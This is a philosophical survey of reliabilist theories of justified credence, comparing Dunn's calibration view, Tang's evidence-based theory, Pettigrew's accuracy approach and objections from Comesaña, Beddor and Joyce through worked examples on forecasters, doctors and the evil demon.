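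The finger processes can differ in reliability once we look beyond the hundred patients. Dunn distinguishes two situations. In the first, 70% of swollen fingers are generally broken. In the second, that figure is an accident, and only the rates for mild and severe pain are stable. Suppose that at a nearby hospital 80 of every 100 patients with swollen fingers are in a lot of pain. If the rates for pain are the same there, 82 of the fingers are broken. Someone going by swelling alone would still give 0.7 and would now have a calibration score of 0.0144, while someone who also asked about pain would still be perfectly calibrated. Using more evidence can therefore make a process more reliable by Dunn's own standard, because the process stays calibrated when the mix of cases changes. But if the overall rate is as stable as the others, Dunn accepts that the processes are equally reliable.

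The alarms aren't much of a problem for a theory of justification. Someone who hears the sound and has no other evidence seems fully justified in being 60% confident, and our preference for the shadow alarm is about which equipment to buy.

A variation on the finger case, which Dunn credits to an anonymous referee, is harder to answer. In it, one doctor can use both processes. His patient has a swollen finger and a lot of pain, but he considers only the swelling and arrives at a credence of 0.7. The process he used is perfectly calibrated, so his credence ought to be fully justified, but it doesn't seem justified at all, because he could easily have reached 0.9 by using the other process.

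Dunn says that this kind of difficulty affects reliabilism in general. He imagines overhearing someone in the hallway say that it is raining while reading on a website that it isn't. Both sources are reliable, and a simple reliabilist theory doesn't settle what to believe. Neither the remark nor the website includes the other's information, so it is unclear which to follow. In the finger case the better choice is clear, because one process uses everything the other uses and the pain as well. Dunn thinks it plausible that the doctor would be more justified in following that process for this reason, and he says that the relationship between justification and reliability must then be slightly more complicated than he had assumed.

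"Slightly" seems an understatement. If Dunn is right about the doctor, one credence can be better justified than another even when equally reliable processes produced them. Reliabilists then cannot infer how justified a credence is from the reliability of the process that produced it, even when everyone agrees which process that was.

### Repairing a record

Forecasters can also improve their calibration by announcing credences they don't have. Suppose a forecaster has announced 0.8 on twenty days and it rained on only 14 of them (70%), so she has been overconfident. On each of the next ten days, she can see that rain is certain. If she honestly announces 1, her calibration score for the thirty days will be about 0.007. If she announces 0.8 instead, she will have thirty forecasts of 0.8 with 24 wet days, which is exactly 80%, and her score will be 0.

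If she repairs her record, the public gets worse forecasts and her Brier score worsens from about 0.147 to 0.16. But if she is judged on calibration alone, she does better by hiding what she knows. In the last section, someone sure that 70% of some propositions were true had no incentive to exaggerate because they had to give all the propositions the same credence. A forecaster who can move days from one group to another can use good forecasts to make up for bad ones.

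This is a good reason not to pay forecasters by their calibration. By itself it is no objection to a theory of justified credence, because such a theory assesses what the forecaster believes, and on those ten days she is certain of rain whatever she announces. But her credences could contain the same errors. Suppose that she has a credence of 0.8 in rain when she sees a bank of dark cloud, though it rains only 70% of the time after such cloud. She also has a credence of 0.8 when she sees rain already falling on the hills upwind, though after that it always rains in town. If she sees the cloud twice as often as the rain on the hills, it rains on 80% of the days when her credence is 0.8. This pattern can be stable, so checking Dunn's nearby situations won't expose the errors.

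She is in a worse position than the forecaster who always announces 0.2, whose credence at least suits the one piece of evidence she uses. Her credence is too high for the cloud and too low for the rain on the hills. Whether a calibration theorist can say so depends on how many processes she uses to predict rain. If she uses only one, its calibration score is 0. If responding to cloud is one process and responding to the hills is another, their scores are 0.01 and 0.04, and neither is perfectly reliable. The second description seems better because each credence should suit the evidence that prompted it, but that requirement has to come from something other than calibration.

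### Refinement as a separate virtue

Dunn gives the same reply to the finger and alarm examples, and it could be extended to most of these rules. He replies that calibration measures reliability, and that the less useful processes are just as reliable but lack some other epistemic virtue. He supports this with a comparison like the one he made about clouds, but here the less informative beliefs are that a finger is either broken or jammed.

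Dunn suggests that the refinement score captures the missing virtue, which he describes as something like the ability to discriminate, or potential informativeness. He connects it to what Goldman called "power", the capacity to produce many true beliefs in answer to the questions one wants to answer. For Goldman, a person low in power has little information because they have few beliefs on the questions that interest them. Dunn points out that someone can have a credence on every question and still have little information, because all the credences are close to one half. If refinement measures power, it measures how informative a person's credences are rather than how many questions they cover.

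Statisticians also value refinement separately from calibration. Foster and Hart (2023) argue in *Calibeating* that we should use Brier scores to identify expert forecasters, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, whereas refinement is a sign of expertise.

However, the raw refinement score is a poor guide to how well someone discriminates unless we compare processes on the same propositions. The forecaster who announces 0.2 every day scores 0.16. The doctor who goes by swelling and pain scores 0.17, which is worse, although the doctor distinguishes between patients and the forecaster doesn't distinguish between days. The forecaster scores well because most days are dry. Dunn's own example has the same problem. He imagines a question with eleven equally likely answers, and a process that gives 0.5 to one and 0.05 to each of the others. If the process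 is calibrated, its refinement score is about 0.066, which he calls fairly good and takes as a sign that refinement tracks informativeness. But giving each answer a credence of one eleventh would already score about 0.083, so most of the good score comes from ten of the eleven answers being false.

We can easily fix this by measuring how much a process improves on the score someone would get by announcing the base rate for the same propositions. The forecaster's improvement is 0, and the doctor's is 0.04.

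It is harder to say how the missing virtue bears on justification. If justification depends on reliability alone, then the forecaster's credences are fully justified, as are Lisa's credences of 0.5, and we have to explain away the strong impression that they aren't. If justification also requires good refinement, then the witness who got a brief look at the assailant in poor light isn't fully justified, because a calibrated process that gives only credences of 0.6 has a refinement score of 0.24, almost the worst possible. Dunn's main objection to Brier Reliability was that it made such credences impossible to justify fully, and requiring good refinement would have the same result. Measuring improvement on the base rate doesn't help either, because someone who knows only the base rate can't improve on it, yet seems perfectly justified in following it.

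Unlike the witness, the forecaster had better evidence to use. A refinement score can't reflect this difference, because it depends only on the credence given to each proposition and whether the proposition was true.

Dunn also considers why anyone should care about a kind of reliability that guarantees neither closeness to the truth nor useful information. Part of his answer is that we care about justification. Hume's problem of induction is unsettling because it threatens to show that none of our beliefs about the future is justified, and reliabilists can't answer the problem for credences until they know what a reliable credence is. This is a fair answer if reliability is most of what makes credences justified. The trivially calibrated rules make that doubtful, so it's hard to defend the importance of calibration against them by pointing out that justification matters.

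### The deceived twin

These examples all concern whether calibration is enough for justification. The evil demon case, which Stewart Cohen raised in 1984 against reliabilism about ordinary belief, is also a problem for the view that calibration is necessary but not sufficient.

Beddor calls the demon's victim Ben and his undeceived counterpart Gwen. They have the same basic beliefs, but most of Ben's are false in his world and in all nearby worlds.

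If we give them credences, Ben's failure is the reverse of the forecaster's. Suppose that every proposition to which Ben gives a high credence because of his eyesight is false. His refinement score for those propositions is 0, the best possible, and his entire Brier score comes from bad calibration. A neighbour who decides on a whim to give credence 0 to everything he seems to see would be perfectly calibrated. If we assess people by the frequencies in their own world, we have to say that the neighbour's whim produces justified credences and Ben's careful looking doesn't.

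Dunn's appeal to nearby situations helps with smaller deceptions. If a prankster tampers with a forecaster's barometer for one night, her forecast will be based on a false reading. But her process may still be close to calibrated across nearby situations, because in many of them the prankster leaves the barometer alone. The appeal doesn't help Ben, because the demon is active in every nearby situation.

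Dunn seems to share the intuition about people like Ben. When he compares the cardinal process to Cohen's deceived twin, he treats the twin's belief as justified even though an unreliable process produced it. If Dunn means to endorse this, he can't also hold that justification requires calibration, and Calibration Reliability can only be a theory of reliability.

Externalists, who think justification can depend on facts the believer can't discover from the inside, have other answers. Beddor cites Clayton Littlejohn and Timothy Williamson for the view that Ben's beliefs are unjustified but excusable. He can't detect the demon, so we shouldn't blame him for being deceived. This explains why we feel reluctant to criticise Ben, but it has more difficulty explaining the contrast between him and other victims of the same demon. Suppose one of them forms credences by wishful thinking and, through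 no fault of his own, can't stop. He is as badly calibrated as Ben and equally blameless, but Ben still seems to be doing something right that the wishful thinker isn't. A defender of the excuse view can say that Ben has good habits that would serve him well in a better world. That is plausible, though it sounds very much like what other people mean by calling him justified.

Another answer, which Beddor attributes to Peter Graham, is to assess a person's beliefs in normal conditions instead of in nearby worlds. Conditions are normal when they suit the person's belief-forming faculties, perhaps because they let those faculties fulfil their function. Normal conditions contain no demons, so on this view Ben's beliefs count as reliable and he is as justified as Gwen. His whimsical neighbour's beliefs rightly count as unreliable.

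Appealing to normal conditions works better for belief than for credence. To defend Ben's belief that there is a tree in front of him, we need only say that eyesight is mostly right in normal conditions. But suppose he is 70% confident that a figure across a crowded station is his sister. That credence is calibrated only if, in normal conditions, about 70% of such figures are who they seem to be. This depends on how crowded stations normally are and how many people normally look like his sister, and it's hard to see how the function of human eyesight could determine either.

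The answer also changes what a track record can show. Ben could record his credences for fifty years, and a being outside the demon's control could mark every one of them as a failure. On this view, the record would be no evidence that any of them was unjustified, because Ben formed none of them in normal conditions.

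## Adding the believer's evidence to the criterion

Some calibrated people, such as the forecaster who announces 0.2 every morning, don't use evidence they have, and a calibration score can't reflect this. Tang therefore requires a credence to match the frequency of truth given the evidence it rests on.

### Three theories that leave out the evidence

Tang reaches this view by comparing three other ways of extending reliabilism to credences. On all of them, a credence is justified if and only if the right sort of process caused it, but they differ about which sort that is:

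- **(Probability)**: the process tends to produce credences that match, or nearly match, the objective probabilities of the propositions.
- **(Calibration)**: the process is calibrated, or nearly so.
- **(Brier)**: the process tends to produce credences with a low average Brier score.

An objective probability is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. One example is the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within the hour.

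Tang's main case against (Probability) is about Jack, who makes a series of assertions on matters we know nothing about. We do know that 60% of the time he asserts something he knows to be true, and the other 40% something he knows to be false. A credence of 0.6 in each assertion seems justified. But suppose that, unknown to us, every proposition he asserts has an objective probability of either 1 or 0. Then 0.6 is never close to the objective probability, so (Probability) implies that our credence is unjustified. (Calibration) correctly counts it as justified, because 60% of what Jack asserts is true.

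Tang also argues that (Probability) rules out an omniscient God who is justified in giving credence 1 to every truth, including truths whose objective probability was middling. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since some philosophers deny that propositions about an open future are true or false yet.

The forecaster who always announces 0.2 is a counterexample to (Calibration). (Brier) avoids this problem, because she would get a better score by raising her credence before wet days and lowering it before dry ones. However, any process that ever produces an intermediate credence has an average Brier score above 0. If a lower score means more justification, no credence from such a process can be perfectly justified. Tang disagrees, because someone who sees the silhouette of what may be a horse, and forms an intermediate credence that it is one, may be responding perfectly to what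 they see.

This resembles Dunn's complaint about middling credences, but Tang adds an explanation. In decision theory, the most rational choice is the one with the highest expected utility, even though another choice sometimes turns out better. Tang allows that certainty in every truth may be the epistemic ideal, but a person can fall short of it without having responded badly to the evidence, just as a rational gambler can lose.

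A defender of (Brier) could say that a credence is perfectly justified when no available process has a better average score. Tang replies that "available" has no good definition. If it means possible under the laws of logic, physics and biology, the standard is too high, because there always seems to be a better process. If it means that the person is able to use the process, the standard is too low. For example, a woman might know that p implies q and that q is false, but be unable to infer that p is false, and so give "p is false" a low credence. Her credence doesn't seem perfectly justified, even if she can do no better. Tang adds that it still wouldn't seem so if nobody in her community could make the inference.

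### Tang's own theory

Tang thinks the three theories fail because they pay too little attention to evidence. Evidentialists, the main rivals of reliabilists, hold that a credence is justified when it fits the believer's evidence, but it is hard for them to explain what "fitting" is without using the notion of justification. Tang finds a reliabilist explanation in the work of William Alston, who held that a belief is justified if its ground (the evidence actually used in forming it) makes it very probable that the belief is true. Tang's version for credences, which he calls (Grounds), has two clauses. A person's credence of x in a proposition is justified if and only if:

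1. **Fit.** The credence rests on some ground, and the objective probability that the proposition is true, given that the credence rests on that ground, equals or approximates x.
2. **Total evidence.** The person has no more inclusive ground on which this probability neither equals nor approximates x.

The ground for a credence in something Jack asserts is that he has just asserted it. Propositions believed on that ground are true 60% of the time, so a credence of 0.6 meets the criterion.

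Tang adds the total-evidence clause to deal with people who ignore what they know. Suppose someone has a visual experience of an elephant and becomes confident that one is there, but ignores their memory of taking a drug that causes elephant hallucinations. Their confidence is unjustified because it fits the visual experience alone but not the experience and the memory together. The forecaster's 0.2 is unjustified for the same reason if she has seen the morning's data.

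Tang's clause requires only that a person's further evidence wouldn't call for a different credence. It would be simpler to require that a credence rest on all the relevant evidence, but the definition would then be circular, because evidence is relevant if it bears on whether the credence is justified. Requiring people to use all their evidence, relevant or not, would force them to base every opinion on every memory.

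(Grounds) also explains what is wrong with the forecaster who gives rain a credence of 0.8 both after dark cloud and after rain on the hills. We now compare her credence on each ground with the frequency of rain given that ground, so her errors no longer cancel out.

### Hypothetical frequencies and one-off events

The objective probabilities in (Grounds) can't be chances, because on some prominent views a deterministic world contains only chances of 1 and 0, and no intermediate credence would then be justified there. The probabilities can't be actual frequencies either. Tang imagines a world with only one coin, which someone tosses only once. The coin's symmetry may justify a credence of 0.5 in heads, but the actual frequency of heads will be 1 or 0. Tang therefore uses hypothetical frequencies, which include what would happen if people tossed the coin, or others like it, many times.

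Some events are hard to imagine happening repeatedly, even hypothetically. Ida has a credence of 0.9 that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher said so. If we count only cases in which she has a credence in this proposition, the frequency of truth is 1 if the teacher is right and 0 if not. Tang also counts other propositions that she comes to believe in a similar way, such as other things her teacher tells her about Darwin. If she gives each of these a credence of 0.9 and about 90% are true, her credence in the date may be justified.

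Sometimes a person's evidence doesn't seem to support any exact number. In *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences*, Tang gives the example of a box of balls, where we know only that between 80% and 90% are red. Some philosophers think our credence that the next ball will be red should be the whole interval from 0.8 to 0.9. But the share of truths among a set of propositions is always a single number, so it can't equal an interval. Requiring only that the share fall within the interval is too lenient, since the interval from 0 to 1 would always pass. Tang argues that attempts to extend his own theory to such credences also run into problems.

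### The generality problem

To find the frequency for Ida's credence, we need to know which other cases to count. We can describe Ida as believing what a human being says, what a teacher says, or what her biology teacher says about Darwin in a low voice. Each description applies to a different set of cases, and the share of true propositions may differ between sets. This is the generality problem again. Tang doesn't claim to solve it fully, but he adopts an answer from Alston.

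Alston holds that people form each belief through a particular psychological mechanism. The mechanism responds to some features of its input and not others, and this determines which cases count. Suppose that Ida's mechanism assigns a confidence of 0.9 to whatever her biology teacher says about Darwin. Cases in which the teacher speaks in a high voice then count, since pitch doesn't affect the mechanism. What her father tells her doesn't count, because she trusts him less on such matters and a different mechanism processes what he says.

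This answer assumes what Alston calls psychological realism, that a determinate mechanism produced every belief. He gives some reasons for this but no full defence, and it is doubtful in some cases. For example, if the teacher has only ever talked to Ida about Darwin, nothing in her past behaviour shows whether she trusts him only on Darwin or on biology generally. There may be a fact about her brain that settles this, but Alston's answer requires such a fact for every belief.

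In *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, Comesaña restates an answer that relies on evidence instead of mechanisms. Two people can have the same belief and the same evidence, but one may base the belief on the evidence while the other believes out of wishful thinking. Every theory of justification has to distinguish them, so it needs the notion of basing a belief on evidence. We can then use that notion to describe the process as believing a certain proposition on the basis of certain evidence.

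Comesaña's answer doesn't require a determinate mechanism behind every belief, but it does need an account of what evidence is and what it takes to base a belief on it. It also ties the process to one proposition, which brings back the problem from the example of Darwin's birth. Alston also wanted to hold the proposition fixed, but Tang doesn't, so that he can count the teacher's other remarks.

Tang adds that rival reliabilist theories face the generality problem too, because we can't say whether a process is calibrated, or has a good Brier score, until we know which process it is. That is true, but it shows only that the problem is no reason to prefer another reliabilist theory to his.

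### Ball 73 and the die

Pettigrew agrees with Tang about grounds but rejects the total-evidence clause. In *What is justified credence?*, he first considers an urn of 100 numbered balls, half of them white and half black. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but bases their credence that it is white only on its number, and sets it at 0.5. This fits the ground they used, since half the balls are white. But given the colour they saw, the probability is close to 1. On Tang's theory, the credence is therefore unjustified.

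A 2017 version of *What is justified credence?* accepted this verdict and used the same clause to repair Dunn's theory. The later version dropped the clause because of a case involving a die.

Mia and Tom know that a die is fair. A friend who has seen how it landed tells Mia that the number is less than 4, and also that it is greater than 1. He tells Tom that it is 2 or 3. Both now know the same thing about the number. Both ignore what the friend said and, because the die is fair, give a credence of 0.5 to the number being even.

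According to (Grounds), Tom's credence is justified and Mia's is not. The probability of an even number is 0.5 given that the die is fair, and still 0.5 given that the number is 2 or 3. But one of Mia's grounds is that the die is fair and the number is less than 4, and given that, the probability is only 1/3. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat Tom and Mia differently, and he seems right.

He therefore replaces Tang's single notion with two. A credence is doxastically justified if it fits the ground used, and propositionally justified if it fits the most inclusive ground. Mia's and Tom's credences are justified in both ways, while the credence about ball 73 is only doxastically justified.

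The die example is a good objection to the wording of Tang's clause, but a smaller change would answer it. Tang could check a credence against only the ground it rests on and the most inclusive ground the person has. Mia and Tom would then get the same verdict, and the credence about ball 73 would still be unjustified. So the die example doesn't show that someone can ignore the colour of a ball in front of them and still hold a doxastically justified credence about it.

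### How Dunn's theory and Tang's become the same

Pettigrew also argues that Dunn's theory and Tang's, once we repair them, justify exactly the same credences. Dunn's theory concerns only reliability, so Pettigrew first adds the claim that a credence is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By Comesaña's answer to the generality problem, the process behind a credence is the process of giving credence x to a proposition X on the basis of ground g.
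2. This process only ever produces one credence, x. It is therefore calibrated if X is true in a share x of the nearby situations in which the process operates.
3. Those are the nearby situations in which the person has ground g.
4. The share of those situations in which X is true is, more or less, the hypothetical frequency of X given that the person has g.
5. So the process is calibrated, or nearly so, if and only if x equals or approximates that frequency.

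The last line is Tang's fit clause. If g is the most inclusive ground the person has, then by the same reasoning the two theories agree about propositional justification.

Dunn could assess a process by its whole record, including credences formed on different grounds. The repaired theory instead requires a person's credences to match the frequencies within each group of cases that share a ground. This much stronger requirement is why the forecaster with the dark cloud and the hills no longer passes.

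The proof also works less well for Ida. The process in step 1 concerns a single proposition, so the share in step 2 is the share of situations in which that proposition is true. If Darwin was born in 1809 in all the nearby situations, the share is 1 and so is the right credence for Ida. If the teacher has the year wrong, the right credence is presumably 0. Tang got 0.9 by counting other propositions about Darwin. Pettigrew describes Tang's frequencies as covering propositions "like" X, but Pettigrew's own process covers only X. The theories therefore coincide for propositions that are true in some nearby situations and false in others. For Darwin's birth they coincide only if Pettigrew widens the process, and he would then need another way to decide how wide to make it.

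### Why match the frequencies?

Pettigrew thinks Dunn and Tang pick out the right credences for the wrong reason, and so can't solve the Connection Problem, which is to explain why anyone should want their credences to match the frequencies. Dunn and Tang built their theories by analogy with theories of justified belief. They noticed that a justified belief has a high probability of truth, and inferred that a justified credence matches a probability. Pettigrew thinks this is the wrong lesson to draw from the analogy. He starts instead from accuracy, which he takes to be what makes beliefs and credences valuable.

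Consider belief first. Suppose that believing a truth or disbelieving a falsehood has value R, believing a falsehood or disbelieving a truth has value −W, and suspending judgement has value 0. Pettigrew assumes that W is greater than R, since otherwise believing both a proposition and its negation would be at least as good as suspending judgement on both. If the objective probability of the proposition given the person's ground is p, the expected values are:

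Belief: pR − (1 − p)W

Disbelief: (1 − p)R − pW

Suspension: 0

Belief has the highest expected value when p is greater than W/(R + W). If being wrong is three times as bad as being right is good, the threshold is 0.75, so it's better to believe at a probability of 0.8 and to suspend judgement at 0.7. This gives a reason for the reliabilist's requirement that a justified belief have a high probability of truth, and it sets how high that probability must be.

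The same reasoning applies to credences. On any strictly proper measure, a credence of p has the best expected accuracy, and if the measure is continuous, credences close to p are nearly as good. So matching the probability is worthwhile because it is the best way to pursue accuracy with the evidence used.

Pettigrew also gives a version for processes, on which a justified credence comes from a process with at least as much expected value as any available alternative. He counts a process as available exactly when the person has the ground it uses. For doxastic justification, the only alternatives to a credence are other credences formed on the same ground. This avoids Tang's dilemma about availability, since certainty in every truth is no longer an option, and availability doesn't depend on what the person is clever enough to do. Tang considered defining availability by evidence, but thought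 that anyone with an account of which credences fit the evidence might as well use that account directly.

The disagreement is therefore about explanation, and it may be smaller than Pettigrew suggests. Tang had already compared a justified intermediate credence to a choice that maximises expected utility, while granting that truth may be the ultimate epistemic value. This is close to Pettigrew's answer, but Pettigrew adds the proof that if the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, valuing accuracy leads to matching one's credence to the probability.

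### Reaching the right number in the wrong way

The short, unfinished draft *On Justified Credence* describes cases where someone's credence matches the objective probability given their evidence but doesn't seem justified. In one example, someone gives 0.8 to "A but not B" and 0.01 to "B but not A". They have the two probabilities swapped, but the sum is the same, so their credence of 0.81 that exactly one of A and B is true is correct.

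The draft then argues that we can't fix this by requiring justified credences in both parts of the disjunction. For example, someone might read stock option prices in a newspaper and correctly work out a probability of 0.37 that a derivative will be worth at least 100 on a certain date. Their credence of 0.63 that it will be worth less than 100 is justified, even if they are only guessing how likely it is to be worth 80 or less and how likely it is to be worth between 80 and 100.

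A theory can distinguish these cases if it makes justification depend on what each credence is based on. The 0.63 is based on the newspaper, not the guesses, while the 0.81 is based on two bad credences. For Tang, a credence based on other credences is justified only if those are justified too, so he can say that the 0.81 is unjustified. The example is a problem only for Pettigrew's propositional justification, which ignores how the person arrived at the credence.

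The draft's example of a square is harder for Pettigrew. A student who confuses area with perimeter multiplies the side of a square by 4, and so becomes nearly certain that a square with sides of length 4 has an area of 16. This is necessarily true, so its probability is 1 whatever the ground, and the credence counts as doxastically justified on Pettigrew's account. Tang's wider set of cases gives a better result, because the same method gives wrong areas for sides of 3 and 5. Like Ida's case, this one suggests we shouldn't tie a process to a single proposition.

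*On Justified Credence* then proposes a stricter condition, that a credence is justified only if it matches the objective probability and the person is certain that it does. In its example, someone has the ideal credence of 0.4 and thinks the ideal credence is probably within about 0.01 of that. An informed friend tells them that the ideal credence isn't above 0.41. They are now better informed, but ruling out the higher values should lower their credence below 0.4, so they no longer have the ideal credence. The draft concludes that they weren't fully justified to begin with.

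The change is very small, though. If their uncertainty followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, their credence would fall to about 0.397. Tang and Pettigrew require only an approximate match, so they can say that the credence was justified both before and after the change. Requiring certainty would leave almost nobody with a justified credence.

### Comesaña's doubt about reduction

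Comesaña accepts the structure of these theories but thinks that frequencies are the wrong sort of probability. Suppose you know nothing about oaks, but you can see the shape of a leaf, and a share n of leaves with that shape come from oaks. If you form a credence that the leaf is from an oak based on its shape, and that credence happens to be n, then it fits your ground and you have no better ground. The credence still seems entirely unjustified.

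Tang might reply that a guess involves a different mechanism, which produces other numbers on other occasions and rarely gets the frequency right. This deals with a single lucky guess, but it doesn't help if you were born with a disposition to give n to leaves of that shape. You would then be much like BonJour's clairvoyant, who is reliable without having any idea why.

A reliabilist could also say that you aren't basing your credence on the shape unless you appreciate how it bears on the question. Comesaña answers that this appreciation would itself have to be justified. If it has to rest on further evidence whose bearing you also appreciate, there is a regress. The regress could stop at evidence that justifies even if you don't appreciate its bearing, but then the original objection returns. Or it could stop at an appreciation that is justified without evidence, but that contradicts theories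 on which every justified credence rests on a ground.

He also argues that matching the frequencies isn't necessary. Imagine an environment in which evolution favours variety in the colours of birds, so that the more black ravens you see, the less probable it is that all ravens are black. If you don't know this, it would be irrational to become more doubtful that all ravens are black as you see more black ones. The case resembles the evil demon problem, because a sensible response to the evidence doesn't match the actual frequencies.

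Comesaña thinks both problems arise because frequencies are contingent. It is rational to match them only after learning what they are, and learning already involves rational belief, so frequencies can't explain rationality. He replaces them with evidential probabilities, which are the credences it is rational to have given certain evidence. These don't vary from world to world, and we would have to discover them by reasoning instead of observation.

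With this change, his counterexamples become impossible. If someone's credence in a proposition is unjustified, the proposition's evidential probability must be a different number. Comesaña concedes that this may look too easy and may be circular. He also accepts that it gives up the reliabilist's promise to explain justification in terms that don't already involve it, which is why Tang had avoided evidential probabilities. They give the right verdicts without explaining them, whereas frequencies would provide an explanation but seem to count lucky credences as justified.

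### Beddor's reliable priors

Beddor tries to keep the explanation by applying reliabilism to a person's prior credences, the ones they had before any evidence. Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability, and that the person responds to new evidence by conditionalising. This means that their new credence in a proposition is their old credence in it given what they have learned. The resulting credences therefore depend on the prior ones. Beddor's example is Ira, who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese. If Ira is consistent about it, he breaks neither rule, and conditionalising will never make him less certain.

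Beddor proposes that a prior credence is justified only if its average accuracy across relevantly similar situations is high enough. He measures accuracy as 1 minus the squared distance from the truth, so here higher scores are better. Suppose there are two such situations, and it is raining in one of them. The scores for three credences in rain are:

| Credence in rain | Accuracy if it rains | Accuracy if it doesn't | Average |
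|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best credence is 0.5, the share of situations in which it rains. More generally, Beddor proves that on any strictly proper measure, the most reliable prior gives equal credence to each of the relevantly similar situations and none to any others. Its credence in each proposition therefore equals the share of those situations in which the proposition is true, so aiming for accuracy again leads to matching a frequency. Ira's certainty scores badly because the moon isn't made of cheese in any situation like ours.

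Credences formed in response to evidence need a different test. Suppose you look out of the window, it appears to be raining, and such appearances are right 90% of the time. You should raise your credence from 0.5 to 0.9, but as the table shows, a fixed credence of 0.9 does worse on average than 0.5 across all the situations. Beddor therefore scores how you update your credence in response to evidence. If you would move to 0.9 when it appears to be raining and to 0.1 when it appears to be dry, and both appearances are right 90% of the time, your average accuracy is 0.91.

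Certainty in every truth would score even better, but Beddor counts an updating process as available only if it always gives the same response to the same evidence. He uses a theorem of Hilary Greaves and David Wallace to show that conditionalising is the most reliable available process if your priors are as reliable as possible. The result assumes that you learn only truths and that, when you learn something, you also learn that you have learned it. It doesn't extend to people with bad priors. If Ira thinks each green emerald makes the next one less likely to be green, he would be more reliable conditionalising someone else's priors than his own.

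Beddor thinks it can be rational for people to match the frequencies without first learning them, so he rejects the premise behind Comesaña's objection. But the intuition about the oak leaf remains. If your priors happened to connect that shape with oaks to degree n, they would be reliable on this point, and Comesaña could again object that they were reliable by luck.

Beddor charges that reliabilists let people break Bayesian norms and still be fully justified. Lisa illustrated this for Dunn's theory, but the charge also applies to Tang and Pettigrew. The example of the broken fingers shows how this can happen with Pettigrew's doxastic justification. A doctor might have a credence of 0.7 that a finger is broken, based on its being swollen, and a credence of 0.1 that it is not broken, based on its being swollen and very painful. Each credence fits its ground, but they add up to 0.8 when they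 should add up to 1.

The charge is weaker against propositional justification. If all of a person's credences exactly match the frequencies given the same inclusive ground, the credences obey the rules of probability because the frequencies do. The person can then break the rules only slightly, and only because the criterion allows approximate matches.

Beddor's own theory doesn't rule out such people either. Because he asks only for the best accuracy a person can achieve, incoherent priors can be justified if the person can't do better. He says their priors still fall short of the reliabilist ideal, because the most reliable priors are always coherent. He also allows that someone who can't conditionalise may be justified in using a simpler rule of thumb. The woman who can't infer that p is false might then be justified in her low credence, the result that led Tang to reject ability as a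 standard.

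## What theorems about calibration prove

Beddor derives from accuracy that the most reliable priors, in his sense, obey the rules of probability. Bas van Fraassen (1983) and Abner Shimony (1988) had earlier tried to derive those rules from calibration. They argued that credences that break the rules can't match the frequencies in any possible world. If they are right, calibration would explain part of what makes credences rational, even if it doesn't by itself make them justified.

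### Calibration and the rules of probability

The rules of probability require credence 1 in logical truths and 0 in contradictions. If two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. A person's credences in a proposition and its negation must therefore add up to 1.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads on its next toss, and 0.6 that it won't. We then compare each credence with the frequency over ten tosses. The first credence matches the frequency only if six tosses land heads. But then only four don't, so the second credence is too high, and no sequence of tosses can make both credences match.

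The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* sets out the general argument:

1. The goal of a credence in a proposition is to match the frequency of truths among relevantly similar propositions.
2. A rational person doesn't adopt credences that have no possibility of reaching this goal.
3. Given certain assumptions about similarity, credences match the frequencies in some possible world if and only if they obey the rules of probability and are all fractions.
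4. So a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability.

One half of the theorem in step 3 holds because frequencies are proportions, and proportions add up as the rules require. We prove the other half by taking credences that obey the rules and describing a world whose frequencies match them. For example, if someone gives 0.2 to rain, 0.3 to snow and 0.5 to neither, their credences match the frequencies over ten days with two of rain, three of snow and five of neither.

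The restriction to fractions of whole numbers is awkward because it rules out a credence of exactly 1/√2 (about 0.707). A defender can avoid it by replacing actual frequencies with the frequency that outcomes would approach as the number of similar propositions grew, though critics doubt that there is always a fact about what that frequency would be. Alternatively, the defender can keep actual frequencies and require only that credences could come as close to them as we like.

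Step 2 is also open to doubt. Many sensible people would take £99 for certain over a gamble that pays either £100 or nothing. A rule against giving up a chance of the best possible outcome would forbid that choice. It isn't clear why we should accept such a rule for credences if we reject it for money.

The assumptions about similarity matter most. Lisa broke the rules of probability by giving 0.5 to both "P or not P" and its negation, but she was still perfectly calibrated. This is because the score groups propositions only by the credence they receive, which puts "P or not P" with ordinary propositions that are true half the time. The theorem excludes her case only by assuming that similarity respects logic, so that a logical truth is never grouped with a contradiction.

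Van Fraassen also assumed that we can always add more propositions of the same form to a person's opinions. If someone has a credence that a coin will land heads, we can add any number of similar coins, give each the same credence and let them land independently. James Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, calls assumptions like this extremely strong and rather ad hoc. The assumption is natural for coins, but suppose someone is 70% confident that the universe had a beginning. It's hard to see why their rationality should depend on opinions about a hundred other universes.

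### Joyce's objection to calibration

Joyce's main complaint is that calibration isn't a reasonable measure of how accurate credences are. Suppose that two of four propositions are true and two are false. Here are three sets of credences:

| Credences in the two truths | Credences in the two falsehoods | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
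| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Every credence in the second row is closer to the truth than the corresponding credence in the first row, but the first row has the better calibration score.

A defender of calibration can reply that this begs the question, since they deny that credences aim at the truth in this sense. Joyce's further example is harder to dismiss. Someone has the credences in the third row, with strong evidence for the propositions they believe to degree 0.9. They then learn that exactly two of the four propositions are true, but not which two. They should presumably keep their high credences and lower the others to nearly 0. But they can guarantee a perfect calibration score by ignoring their evidence and lowering the high credences to 0.5, because all four propositions will then be in one group, and exactly half of that group is true.

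This counts against calibration as a goal that a person should pursue with each new piece of evidence. It counts less directly against Dunn, who uses calibration to assess processes over many cases and allows that refinement is also valuable. Tang can say that a credence of 0.5 doesn't fit the strong evidence.

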